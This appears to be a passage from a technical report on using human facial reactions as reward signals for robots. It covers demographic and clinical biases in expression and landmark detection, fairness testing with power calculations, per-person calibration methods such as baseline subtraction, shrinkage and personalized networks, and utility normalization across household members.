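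Adding training images of an underrepresented group may not make the software more accurate for that group. Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023), in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, trained networks on samples in which one racial group ranged from absent to twice as common as each of the others. With a small set of posed photographs of children, the F1 score for that group rose by an average of 27 points as the sample approached balance. With 3,500 AffectNet images from each of the other groups, changing the group's share made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that biased labels may be one reason, since balancing the sample does not correct them.

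### Labels that depend on who is smiling

Annotators can label the same facial movement differently on women and men. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used OpenFace to find faces with the same movements and compared their labels. Among AffectNet faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, annotators labeled 73% of the women and 61% of the men happy. When the cheeks were also raised, the figures were 86% and 78%. Annotators were also more likely to label men "angry" for the same movements. Chen and Joo found no such bias in two smaller laboratory datasets.

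A network trained on biased labels learns the bias. In a test set where 36% of each gender looked happy, a network trained on another internet collection labeled 39% of women and 33% of men happy. When Chen and Joo altered the training labels to remove the gender difference, the figures became 37% and 36%.

If each "happy" label counts as a reward of +1, a man's smile gives the robot less reward on average than the same smile from a woman. This error adds to the real difference in how often women and men smile. A learner that uses action units instead of emotion names can avoid this error if the software detects the units equally well in everyone. OpenFace detected raised cheeks with about 86% accuracy and raised lip corners with about 89% in both genders. But *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (2025) cites earlier work that found gender and ethnic gaps in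 action-unit detection, so a designer should check every unit the learner depends on.

### Skin color

Khan and Stinson also ran two expression models, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, on a collection of faces labeled by apparent race. They then took faces that the models had labeled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous and checked what those faces showed.

| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral |
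|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% |
| Black | 33% | 51% |
| East Asian | 36% | 48% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% | 42% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% |

Of the negative labels, 56% of those given to White people and 84% of those given to Black people were on smiling or neutral faces. A neutral face labeled angry shifts the learner's baseline, as with older people, while a smile labeled angry causes likely approval to be recorded as disapproval.

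These percentages are the share of negative labels that were wrong, not error rates for all faces. If fewer Black people in the collection were really frowning, a larger share of their negative labels would be wrong even if the software treated every face alike. The result shows that negative labels are less reliable for some groups, but it does not show how many negative reactions a robot would record by mistake.

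Direct comparisons by skin tone are still weak. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) found differences of up to 0.08 in F1 score between skin-tone groups on AffectNet, but only 52 of their 2,864 test images showed dark skin, and their model was right just 40% of the time. The results also depended on how they measured skin tone, which is difficult because lighting changes how skin looks. When the model labeled a dark-skinned face happy, it was correct 70% of the time under one grouping method and 33% under the other.

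### General multimodal models

A designer could use a general model that accepts images, instead of specialized software, to describe the person's expression. Recent tests on other tasks show that such models can treat groups of people differently. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini was 90% accurate on average at judging whether photographs showed the same person, but only 80% accurate for Asian women. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) reports that several open models tended to attribute negative personality traits to people with darker skin and positive ones to people with lighter skin.

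Hosseini and colleagues tested CLIP, an earlier model that links images to text, on facial expressions. After they trained CLIP further on labeled faces, it and another model with a similar design had the highest bias scores of the seven they compared. This is a reason to test a general model before relying on it, but it doesn't show how current models would perform.

### Faces that the software cannot follow

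Before software can interpret an expression, it usually has to find the face and mark points such as the corners of the mouth. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a recent face-analysis toolkit, still includes this step because changes in head position and face size can spoil the later analysis. Errors can begin when the software looks for the face. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, found that the accuracy of four face detectors varied with gender and skin tone.

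Illness can make facial points harder for software to place. In *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (2019), Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues tested a widely used method on people with paralysis on one side of the face. The average error, scaled by the distance between the eyes, was 8.56 for patients and 7.09 for healthy people. Retraining the method on 1,440 photographs of patients reduced the patients' error to 6.03 without making it less accurate on healthy faces. The test included only ten patients and ten healthy people, all photographed under controlled conditions.

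Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested seven methods on 86 older adults, about half of whom had dementia. The share of faces on which each method placed the landmarks with acceptable accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower for people with dementia than for the others. Retraining improved results for both groups, but a large difference remained.

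Software can misread a face even when its points are well placed. In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) generated artificial faces, reduced the movement on one side and changed nothing else. All 17 expression classifiers they tested responded less strongly. The researchers attribute this to the loss of symmetry, but the altered faces also moved less overall, which could explain part of the weaker response. Either way, a person with one-sided paralysis would have a lower gain.

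According to *Beyond Questionnaires* (2025), OpenFace scores each action unit from 0 to 5, with 0 meaning that it did not detect the unit. If a program also enters 0 when tracking fails completely, the learner can't distinguish the missing reading from a still face and may treat it as indifference.

Suppose the Bayesian learner from the earlier examples records −2 from a typical teacher after a failure and estimates the teacher's evaluation at −1.6. The same failure happens again, and the tracker loses the face. If the program enters a 0, the estimate rises to about −0.9, but if it marks the reading as missing, the estimate stays at −1.6.

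Leaving out lost readings can introduce a different bias if the tracker fails most often during strong reactions. The tracker may lose the face of someone who turns away or covers their mouth when the robot drops a plate, so the data includes only their milder reactions. A designer should record when tracking fails and check whether failures are more common after bad events.

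## Testing whether a learner treats its teachers equally

A learner can do well on average and still fail particular people. In EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues found that scores varied between observers. The differences in faces and software described so far make unequal treatment likely, but only a test of the whole learner can measure it and trace its cause.

### The procedure

1. Recruit people across the range of expressivity. Record a short conversation with each volunteer, measure how much their face moves, and continue until the sample includes enough still faces and enough lively ones. Keep the people who show no reaction to the robot.
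2. Choose events with a known value to each person. Money served this purpose in EMPATHIC, and a researcher could also ask people beforehand to rank the possible outcomes. Show each person about 20 failures, 20 neutral events and 20 successes, in random order.
3. Ask for a separate rating of each event once the reaction to it is over, and keep these ratings from the learner.
4. Run the learner on people who contributed nothing to its training data. If the finished product will adjust to its owner, test it again after the adjustment, on events that played no part in it.
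5. Calculate each person's results before averaging over anyone, and count lost face readings separately.
6. Compare people, and then groups, on detection rate, false alarms, wrong-sign errors and influence on the final policy.

The detection rate is the share of failures the learner flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of neutral events it flags. A wrong-sign error is a success scored as bad or a failure scored as good. A person's influence on the final policy is how closely the robot's eventual behavior follows what that person wants.

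Researchers need the separate rating because people may not mind what the designers regard as a failure. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, coders watched people talk with robots and voice assistants and marked 414 departures from the intended behavior, but only 224 moments when a user tried to interrupt and correct the machine. If someone ignores a failure because it didn't bother them, the learner is right to ignore it too. People with alexithymia find their feelings hard to report, however, so it helps to have both the rating and an event of known value.

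Parreira and colleagues used both kinds of label in their 2026 challenge. In one dataset, the label depended only on whether the video showed a failure. In the other, Bad Idea, 29 people watched the start of a scene and predicted whether it would end well or badly, and each person's prediction was the label. A test of equal treatment needs this second kind of label, but predicting it is not easy. On six new people, the organizers' model ranked a randomly chosen "badly" clip above a "well" clip only 56% of the time.

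The order of events should be random because people may react less as a session goes on. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents two datasets with signs of this. In one, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a humanoid robot and pressed keys to give it feedback. In the other, a robot photographed 40 people, who rated what it did. In the third and fourth Space Invaders games, the robot crossed to the person's side of the screen three times to help, and players' faces moved more on the first visit than on the last. They moved even less in the final two games, but by then the robot came over only after clearing its own side, so players may have had less to react to. In the photography sessions, the decline was statistically significant but slight. A researcher who always showed the failures last could still underestimate everyone's gain.

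### Measuring influence

A researcher can measure each person's influence on a robot in a shared home by replaying the recorded reactions of two people who want opposite things and counting how often the robot does what each person wants. If they feel equally strongly, the robot should do what each wants half the time.

Suppose the typical teacher from the earlier examples values an action at +1 and the low-gain teacher, with a gain of 0.25, values it at −1. A robot that adds up uncorrected reactions will follow the typical teacher's preference 70% of the time after one reaction from each teacher and 98% of the time after sixteen from each, so more data makes the inequality worse.

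A researcher can train a robot that has one owner once on the owner's face and once on their ratings, then compare the two policies. Li and colleagues did something similar with their museum visitors, using keypresses as the ratings. In three of their four conditions, the network classified feedback as positive or negative from the visitor's face with 66% to 73% accuracy, and the simulated agent that learned from these predictions did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, accuracy was 78% and the agent scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from whether the keypresses were actually positive or negative. A person whose face is slightly harder to read could therefore lose most of their influence. The comparison between conditions is rough because the visitors' instructions or incentives also differed.

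*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) used brain signals instead of faces, and the robot learned effectively even though some participants' signals were only slightly more informative than guessing. But the robot also received a reward from the task itself, so its success does not show how much each person contributed. A robot that ignored its owner completely might pass the same test. Researchers should therefore test robots on events about which people's preferences differ, so that the robot cannot satisfy everyone by learning the task.

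### What each pattern reveals

The table adds successes, worth +2, to the earlier comparison of teachers. As before, failures are worth −2, and the learner flags a failure when the reading x is below −1.

| Teacher | Failures flagged | Neutral events flagged | Successes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 84% | 16% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| Low gain (g = 0.25) | 31% | 16% | 7% | 0.5 |
| Negative baseline (b = −1) | 98% | 50% | 2% | 2.0 |
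| High noise (standard deviation of 2) | 69% | 31% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Wrong mapping (g = −1) | 0.1% | 16% | 84% | −2.0 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well a detector separates two kinds of event:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A wrong baseline moves detections and false alarms in the same direction and leaves d′ at 2. The person's face is as informative as anyone else's, but the learner's threshold is in the wrong place.

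Low gain and high noise both reduce detections, but high noise also adds false alarms, while low gain leaves them unchanged. If the learner flags a person's failures less often than their neutral events, by more than chance would explain, the mapping is wrong, because neither low gain nor noise can cause this. If the learner also flags a high share of the person's successes, that would confirm that the mapping's sign is reversed. For someone who smiles at both successes and failures, the learner would flag almost none of either.

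Some causes produce similar flagging rates. If a low-gain teacher's noise shrinks along with their expressions, the learner flags only 2% of failures and almost no neutral events, much as it would for someone with a very positive baseline. The researcher can tell these two causes apart using the raw readings. The baseline is the average reading over neutral events. The gain is the difference between the average readings for successes and failures, divided by the difference in ratings. To find out whether a low gain comes from the person or the software, the researcher can ask a trained coder to score some of the same clips by hand.

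### Why small studies cannot settle the question

Suppose a learner detects 84% of failures for one group and 74% for another. People within each group also differ, and 20 failures give only a rough estimate of any one person's rate. (For someone with a true rate of 84%, the standard error is 8 percentage points.)

If true rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, that contributes a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. The limited number of events contributes p(1 − p)/20, where p is the detection rate. This averages 0.0082 over the two groups, so the total is 0.0307. The number of people needed in each group is

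n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0307 / 0.10² ≈ 48

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real), and the 0.10 is the size of the drop. Since the researcher also has to estimate the variance from the data, about 50 people per group is a sensible target.

Showing each person more failures helps less than recruiting more people. The researcher would need 87 people per group if each person saw five failures, and would still need 36 per group if each saw an unlimited number.

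The 15 points are an assumption, but Liu and colleagues' study of a repeatedly failing robot suggests it is reasonable. In one test, they trained a model on each person's face before any failure and after the first one, then tested it on the same person's reactions to later failures. Accuracy averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points between people. When the training and test frames came from the same shuffled pool, the standard deviation was only 3.2 points, so an easy test can hide differences between people as well as inflate the average.

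With 20 failures per person and the same variance, the smallest gaps a study would have an 80% chance of detecting are as follows.

| People per group | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 points |
| 10 | 22 points |
| 20 | 16 points |
| 50 | 10 points |
| 200 | 5 points |

A study with ten people per group would detect a true gap of 10 points only about a quarter of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the gap, because an observed difference would have to be at least 15 points to be statistically significant.

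A nonsignificant result does not establish equal treatment. With 50 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the observed difference, so even an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true gap of about 7 points. To show that two groups are within 5 points of each other, a researcher would need roughly 200 people in each, even if the true difference were zero.

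### People who show no reaction, or react to everything

In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Maia Stiber, Russell Taylor and Chien-Ming Huang took the unusual step of reporting separately on the people for whom their system was most likely to fail. Twenty-three participants believed they were teaching a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, but the researchers had programmed its movements in advance. The arm placed the first box correctly and dropped the second.

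All 23 participants said they had seen the error, but two showed no visible reaction to it. Two others reacted strongly whenever the robot picked something up, even though everyone had practiced with it beforehand. The researchers left these four out of the training data and tested the system on them afterwards.

The system measured the intensity of 17 action units three times a second. A small neural network classified each reading as a reaction to an error or not, and the program reported an error when enough readings within 3.67 seconds were classified as reactions. The researchers tested it on each of the remaining 19 people in turn, after training it on the other 18. In these tests it missed no errors and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. But it missed the errors of both people who had shown no reaction, and it raised two false alarms per trial for the two who had reacted to ordinary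 movements.

If the two still-faced people are included, the system missed at least 2 of 23 errors, or 9%, instead of none. The miss rate for those two was 100%, but each saw only one error, so we don't know whether their faces would have stayed still at another. The researchers report only the average severity rating, so we also can't rule out that these two minded the error less than the others did.

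The false alarms would be a more serious problem in a reward learner. The researchers attributed all of them to reactions to other things the robot did, such as placing an object correctly. A learner that treated each detection as a negative reward would record a person's pleasure or relief as disapproval, which is a wrong-sign error. The system also entered zeros when neither camera had a good enough view of the face, which made an untracked face look the same as a still one in the data.

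The researchers then tried the system on five new people, who each watched the robot make three errors while sorting pipes and joints. It missed 4 of the 15 errors and took an average of 6.0 seconds to detect one, compared with 3.3 seconds in the first experiment. Training it on one trial from each person and testing it on that person's other trials shortened the delay by 0.74 seconds. The researchers do not report whether this training helped the system detect any of the errors it had missed. They did not try it on the two still-faced participants, whose single trial would have given the system no visible reaction to learn from.

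People who show no reaction may be rare outside the laboratory, if "reaction" includes more than the face. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. Among the 49 people who used it, human coders found reactions to 42 of its 43 errors. The reactions included talking, leaning in and helping the robot. Everyone in a group reacted, but some people who came alone did not. Counting the errors that drew a reaction can miss people who did not react, because one group member's reaction is enough for an error to count.

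The coders saw smiles after 60% of the robot's errors and grimaces after 21%. A learner that counted smiles as approval would therefore have rewarded most of those errors. People also recorded the robot in 44% of the interactions, and their phones would have hidden some faces from the learner.

### Which systems faced new people

A new robot has no data on its owner, so its designers need results from people who were not in the training data. Parreira and colleagues tested their neckband on 25 people, both with and without training data from the person being tested. On new people, it distinguished reactions to failures from neutral moments with 66% accuracy. When the researchers trained a separate model on 5% of a person's own data, accuracy rose to 85%. With OpenFace readings, the figures were 61% and 79%. Picking the 5% at random probably inflated the improvement, as shuffling the frames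 did for Liu and colleagues.

The study also excluded 5 of its 30 recruits, one of them for erratic head movements while the system was being tuned. The same rule could exclude people with Parkinson's disease who have involuntary movements, and they are among the most important people to include in a fairness test.

In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) tested their system live with 14 new people. The system responded to participants' faces and speech, and participants could also tell the robot that it had made a mistake. The researchers counted the errors that participants reported noticing. This was sensible because one of the planned errors was a seven-second pause, which might not bother everyone.

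The system detected every error, but only 38.5% of the detections in an assembly task and 53.8% in a packing task came from spontaneous reactions. Participants reported the rest aloud. Facial movements alone account for about 23% and 46% of the detections, respectively. These figures don't measure how often the system can detect an error from the face, because when someone spoke up quickly, there was no time to detect a reaction on camera. Still, a total of 100% could hide the fact that some people had to report every error themselves. That would be unequal treatment too, particularly for people like the participant who felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong.

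The table shows how researchers tested the main systems.

| Study | People in the test | New to the system? | How the researchers reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, museum visitors | Up to 498 | Yes | By experimental condition |
| *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* | 19, then 5 | Yes | Averages, with the four unusual people separate |
| Stiber and colleagues, live system | 14 | Yes | Totals for each task |
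| *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* | 5 | Yes | Pooled |
| Parreira and colleagues, 2026 challenge | 9 and 6 | Yes | Pooled |
| Parreira and colleagues, neckband | 25 | Both ways | Averages and spread |
| Liu and colleagues | 26 | No | Averages and spread |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to new people. Their best model used face, voice and posture to identify how many failures a person had seen, from zero to three, with 84% accuracy, but only after training on that person's reactions to all three failures.

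Even the challenges with new participants provide little information about each person. The nine people in the larger test set of the 2026 challenge watched only 43 clips without a failure in total, about five each, so one more or one fewer false alarm would change a person's false-alarm rate by about 20 percentage points.

### Results by group

None of these studies breaks down a reward learner's results by culture, gender, autism or Parkinson's disease, and no published study appears to do so for culture or gender. This is less certain for autism and Parkinson's disease, because the clinical literature could also contain relevant results.

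The nearest result comes from an earlier report on the museum experiment. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) found that telling female visitors their facial expressions would count made their agents perform worse, most clearly for girls under 13 and for those whose agents were already doing badly. But the agents learned only from keypresses, so the result does not show that a learner misread anyone's face. The instruction may have distracted these visitors from the keys. Researchers who test for equal treatment should avoid telling people to use their faces, since the instruction can affect groups differently.

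Researchers could answer part of the question with recordings they already have. The museum experiment included 221 female and 340 male visitors from more than 27 countries, and the analysis of their faces covered about 207,000 pieces of feedback. With roughly 200 female and 300 male visitors left after exclusions, a comparison by gender could detect a gap of about 5 points, under the same assumptions as before.

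The Space Invaders dataset that Candon and colleagues released includes each player's demographic details, keypresses and face readings. If its 72 players split evenly into two groups, the dataset could reveal a gap of about 12 points between them. The players were not recruited to study autism or Parkinson's disease, so a comparison for either condition would probably need new participants. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 50 people with the condition and 50 without it.

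## Calibrating the learner to each person

Calibration means adjusting the learner to one person's baseline, gain, noise or mapping. It is the obvious remedy when a test shows that the learner underweights or misreads that person's reactions. The methods below are ordered from least to most demanding.

| Method | What it can repair | What it needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a personal baseline | Baseline | Ordinary video, mostly of a resting face |
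| Divide by personal spread | Part of a difference in gain | Ordinary video that includes reactions |
| Fit the gain from anchor events | Baseline, gain and the gain's sign | Events of known value, from a few to a few dozen |
| Refit part of a network | Mapping, in part | Neutral video at least, and preferably labeled reactions |
| Train a personal model | Mapping | Labeled reactions to both good and bad events |

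### Subtracting a personal baseline

Software that judges each frame separately may mistake a resting face for an expression. Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson (2015), in *Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection*, corrected for this in the detector that OpenFace later adopted. Their program describes the shape and texture of the face in each frame with 1,606 numbers. It calculates the median of each number over the video and subtracts that median from the number's value in every frame. If the face is at rest in more than half of the frames, the medians roughly describe the resting face, and a few strong reactions hardly change them. The program can also update the medians as new video arrives, so a robot doesn't need a separate calibration session.

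The correction improved detection of some movements far more than others. In one dataset, the F1 score for raised outer brows rose from 0.34 to 0.59, and the score for a raised chin rose from 0.15 to 0.44. Detecting lowered brows and lowered lip corners also seemed to require knowing the resting face, but the program detected smiles and raised cheeks fairly well without it. A wrong baseline is therefore more likely to make a robot misread disapproval than approval.

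*OpenFace* (Baltrušaitis, Robinson and Morency, 2016) adds a second correction because its intensity readings for one person can be too high or too low by a constant amount. For each action unit, it takes a low percentile of the person's readings and subtracts it from all of them. In a test on 12 units, this raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.53. The score for lowered brows rose from 0.58 to 0.65, while the score for smiles stayed at 0.82.

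Both corrections assume that people are inexpressive most of the time. In a dataset where this was not true, subtracting the median sometimes made detection worse. The same could happen with someone who smiles politely throughout a robot's visit. The most worrying case is a robot that annoys its owner more than half the time, because the median face is then an annoyed one and the owner's neutral face looks like approval. Designers can reduce this risk by measuring the baseline while the robot is idle.

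### Dividing by personal spread

The next method also adjusts for how much a person's face usually moves. It normalizes each person's expressions using their own average and standard deviation, as Cowen and colleagues did for whole countries. The robot needs no information about which events were good or bad.

This only partly corrects a difference in gain if some of the movement is noise. Suppose a typical teacher has a gain of 1 and a low-gain teacher has a gain of 0.25. Both like half of what a robot does (r = +1) and dislike the other half (r = −1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for both.

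| | Typical teacher | Low-gain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Average reaction, measured from the baseline | ±1 | ±0.25 |
| Spread, including noise | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Average reaction after division | ±0.89 | ±0.45 |

The typical teacher's reactions were four times as strong as the low-gain teacher's before the division and are still twice as strong after it. Most of the low-gain teacher's spread is noise, so the learner divides by too large a number. The learner could estimate the noise while the robot is idle and subtract the noise variance from the total variance before dividing. But for this teacher that means subtracting 0.25 from 0.31, and a small error in either number would change the result greatly.

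Dividing by a person's spread can also amplify noise from someone who has no opinion. Suppose the typical teacher likes an action and a second person is indifferent to everything the robot does. The second person's readings are pure noise, and dividing them by their spread of 0.5 doubles them. If the robot adds one reading from each person, the total is below zero 8% of the time without the division and 21% of the time with it.

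Nor can this method correct a reversed mapping, since a spread is always positive.

### Fitting the gain from anchor events

An anchor event is one whose value to the person is already known, such as the dollar gains and losses in EMPATHIC. The learner can use these events to estimate how much that person's face moves for a given change in value.

Suppose a robot records one person's reactions to ten successes worth +1 and ten failures worth −1, again with noise of 0.5. The readings average 0.05 for the successes and −0.45 for the failures. The baseline is halfway between the two averages, and the gain is half the distance between them:

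b = (0.05 − 0.45)/2 = −0.20

g = (0.05 + 0.45)/2 = 0.25

The standard error of the gain is 0.5/√20, or 0.11, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.47. Twenty events are enough to show that this face responds, and much less than a typical one, but not whether the gain is nearer 0.1 or 0.4.

The robot can improve the estimate by combining it with what it knows about other people. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an individual's estimate toward the population mean. If gains in the population average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the weight on the person's own data is

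w = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.11²) = 0.93

and the new estimate is 0.93 × 0.25 + 0.07 × 1, or about 0.30. With only two events of each kind and the same averages, the standard error is 0.25 and the weight falls to 0.72. The estimate is then about 0.46.

Early estimates of a person's gain are shrunk toward the population average because a few noisy reactions can mislead. If the person's true gain is 0.25, an estimate from four events without shrinkage will fall below zero 16% of the time, and the robot would then treat smiles as signs of failure. An estimate slightly above zero is also a problem. If the estimate is 0.05, dividing by it multiplies every later reading, noise included, by 20.

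This caution delays accurate estimates for people far from the average, while someone with a typical face gets roughly the right weight from the first day. Measured from the right baseline, a failure worth −1 moves this person's face by −0.25 on average. With no anchor events, a learner that assumes a gain of 1 estimates the failure at −0.25. Its estimate reaches −0.54 after two events of each kind and −0.82 after ten of each.

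The assumed spread of gains in the population also matters. If the designers had studied only a group of similar students and found a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimates would be 0.71 after two events of each kind and 0.43 after ten. The sample used to set these population values therefore has to include people with still faces. (Even with a correct gain, the learner should still give noisy readings less weight.)

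A single gain is also wrong for someone whose face responds differently to good and bad events, as it seems to in many people with Parkinson's disease. Estimating separate gains for good and bad events requires neutral events as well. The robot would need about 40 successes, 40 failures and 40 neutral events to estimate each gain with a standard error of 0.11.

Few households will sit through 120 payments, so most anchors will have to come from ordinary use. Candon (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback*, proposes that a robot predict how someone will react and ask for feedback when the actual reaction is very different from the prediction. If it predicted a smile for bringing an ingredient and the person keeps glancing at the recipe instead, it could ask whether it brought the right one. Each answer would also supply an anchor. But a robot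 that asks only after surprising reactions will collect an unrepresentative sample of reactions, and may overestimate the gain of someone who seldom reacts. It should also ask at a few randomly chosen moments.

### Refitting part of a network

The methods so far assume that the learner tracks the right movements. *CLIP-AUTT* (2026), which describes a system that learns each person's pattern of action units, gives the example of people in pain, some of whom tighten their eyes and open their mouths while others raise their cheeks or close their eyelids quickly. A designer can handle such differences by adjusting only a small part of a trained network, as Wang did when refitting final layers for older faces.

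Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition*, adapted an expression recognizer to each person using only video of their neutral face, which is easy to collect. They trained a small add-on network to make the features of one person's face resemble another's without changing the expression that the main network recognized. For each new person, they adjusted only the add-on. After training on 77 people, they tested the method on recordings of ten others who sometimes received painful heat. The average F1 score, out of 100, rose from 65 to 78, and all ten people's scores improved. Training on labeled examples of each person's own reactions gave an average of 90.

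The lowest score after adaptation, 58, was for an older person. The researchers explain that pain reactions in that age group tend to be weaker and more varied, and the network missed many of them. With labeled examples, the same person's score was 92. This suggests that the person's face contained the information needed to detect pain, but that neutral video was not enough for the network to learn how to use it.

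Adaptation can also do harm. Sharafi and colleagues gave the same neutral video to SHOT, an established method that uses the network's own predictions as labels. Such methods normally rely on examples of every expression. SHOT lowered the scores of nine of the ten people, one of them from 82 to 39. A robot that adapts to its owner without checking the results could end up reading that person's expressions worse than it did before adapting.

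A later system uses video that includes reactions, still without labels. Sharafi, Zeeshan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos*, had a network store some of its own predictions and use them as examples for later frames. The danger is that one wrong example makes similar mistakes more likely, and those mistakes then become examples too. The system therefore stores a frame as a reliable example only if it passes three checks:

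1. The prediction matches the most common prediction over the last three frames.
2. The network is confident in it.
3. It agrees with stored examples from the three people in the training data whose faces most resemble this person's.

On the same kind of pain recordings, the adapted network was 81.0% accurate, compared with 69.7% for a network that did not adapt. Without the third check, accuracy was 78.5%. The third check matters because a network can be consistent and confident even when it is wrong. But the check may work poorly for someone with unusual expressions, since even the three closest matches may not be close.

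The average F1 score was 79, but individual scores ranged from 33 to 100. Any of the eight rival methods would have worked better for the person with the lowest score. The system may have learned nothing useful for this person, since a network that gave the same answer to every clip would also score 33 if painful and painless clips were equally common. Sharafi and colleagues recommend judging personalization by each person's results as well as the average.

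### Personalized networks for autistic children

A designer who has labeled reactions can refit more of the network. Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) did so in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* for 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13 (17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia). Each child spent about 25 minutes in a therapy session with NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a therapist. The researchers recorded the children's faces, bodies and voices, and used a wristband to measure signals such as heart rate. Five trained coders watched the sessions and rated the children's valence (how positive or negative they seemed), arousal and engagement.

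Rudovic and colleagues first trained one network on all the children. They then copied its later layers and refitted the copies to each country, to boys and girls within each country, and to each child. The table shows the agreement between the networks and the coders, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 100% for perfect agreement.

| Rating | Shared network | Personalized network | Children with a significant improvement |
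|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 47% | 52% | 24 of 35 |
| Arousal | 57% | 60% | 23 of 35 |
| Engagement | 60% | 65% | 31 of 35 |

Average agreement across the three ratings rose from 54% to 59% after personalization. A reward learner depends mainly on valence, which had the lowest agreement both before and after.

Some children's results got worse, including those of the only two Japanese girls. Their results worsened because the layer for Japanese girls had only their data to learn from and fitted it too closely. Dividing people by country and gender before personalizing can therefore hurt people who have few others like them in the data. The children for whom the shared network worked worst also gained little. Rudovic and colleagues think the network would need more data from these children.

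The test was also easier than real use would be. The researchers randomly assigned 40% of each child's data to training, 20% to choosing the model's settings and 40% to testing, all from a single session. The network might do worse on another day, if the child is tired or the lighting is different. The children did not rate their own feelings, so personalization could teach the network to repeat the coders' misreadings.

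### Training a personal model

A designer with enough labeled reactions can train a model for a single person. In the neckband study, Parreira and colleagues found that models trained on 5% of a person's own data did far better than a model tested on new people. The 25 participants supplied about 89,600 frames in total, so 5% is roughly 180 frames per person, or 15 seconds of video.

But those frames came from random points in the session, an average of about six from each of the 30 videos a participant watched. A model could therefore learn how someone looked during a particular video and recognize other frames from it, without learning how that person reacts to failure in general. The researchers did not test the models on another day.

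Personal data can partly make up for a simpler sensor. With 5% of a person's data, the neckband was 6 percentage points more accurate than OpenFace readings from an ordinary camera, but with 45%, OpenFace was about 1 point more accurate. A robot that one person will use for years may not need special equipment if it can collect enough labeled reactions.

The method fails when a person gives the model nothing to learn from, as with the two still-faced participants in the pasta-unpacking experiment. A personal model is also vulnerable to odd examples at first, so it makes sense to start with a model trained on many people and rely on it less as the person's own data accumulates, much as shrinkage does with the gain.

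### Should everyone have an equal say?

Dividing by spread is appealing in a shared home because nobody gains influence just by having a lively face. Exaggerating every reaction doesn't help either, since someone who doubles all their movements also doubles their spread. The main objection is that this method can't distinguish a person with a still face from a person who cares little.

A person with a gain of 1 whose evaluations are only ±0.25 has average reactions of ±0.25, the same as the low-gain teacher whose evaluations are ±1. Division raises both to ±0.45. This partly corrects the underweighting of the low-gain teacher's evaluations, but it gives the other person's too much weight. Their mild preference now counts half as much as the typical teacher's strong one, when it should count a quarter as much.

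Economists have the same problem when they compare people's utilities. A utility function represents a person's preferences in numbers, but the size of the unit is arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who chooses between coffee and tea, and Bob, who chooses between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone cannot show whether Alice cares twice as much about her choice as Bob does about his.

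One solution is to give each person's best outcome a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0, then add up everyone's values for each outcome. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from a set of conditions on how a group should make choices. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derived it differently, assuming that if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between two options, and nobody else has a preference, then neither option is better for the group. They measure strength of preference on the same scale from 0 to 1, so their result depends on accepting that scale.

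The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as even-handed. One could, for example, set the worst outcome to 0 and make the values of all the outcomes add up to 1. The rule also has a practical weakness for robots, because a single yawn or tracking error could become a person's "best" or "worst" reaction and set the scale for all of that person's other reactions.

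*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* instead defends variance normalization, which gives everyone's values the same variance across the options, as the most plausible way to give each party an equal say. Dividing each person's facial readings by their personal spread equalizes variance in the same way. The article's detailed arguments concern a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right, but they are meant to apply to groups of people as well.

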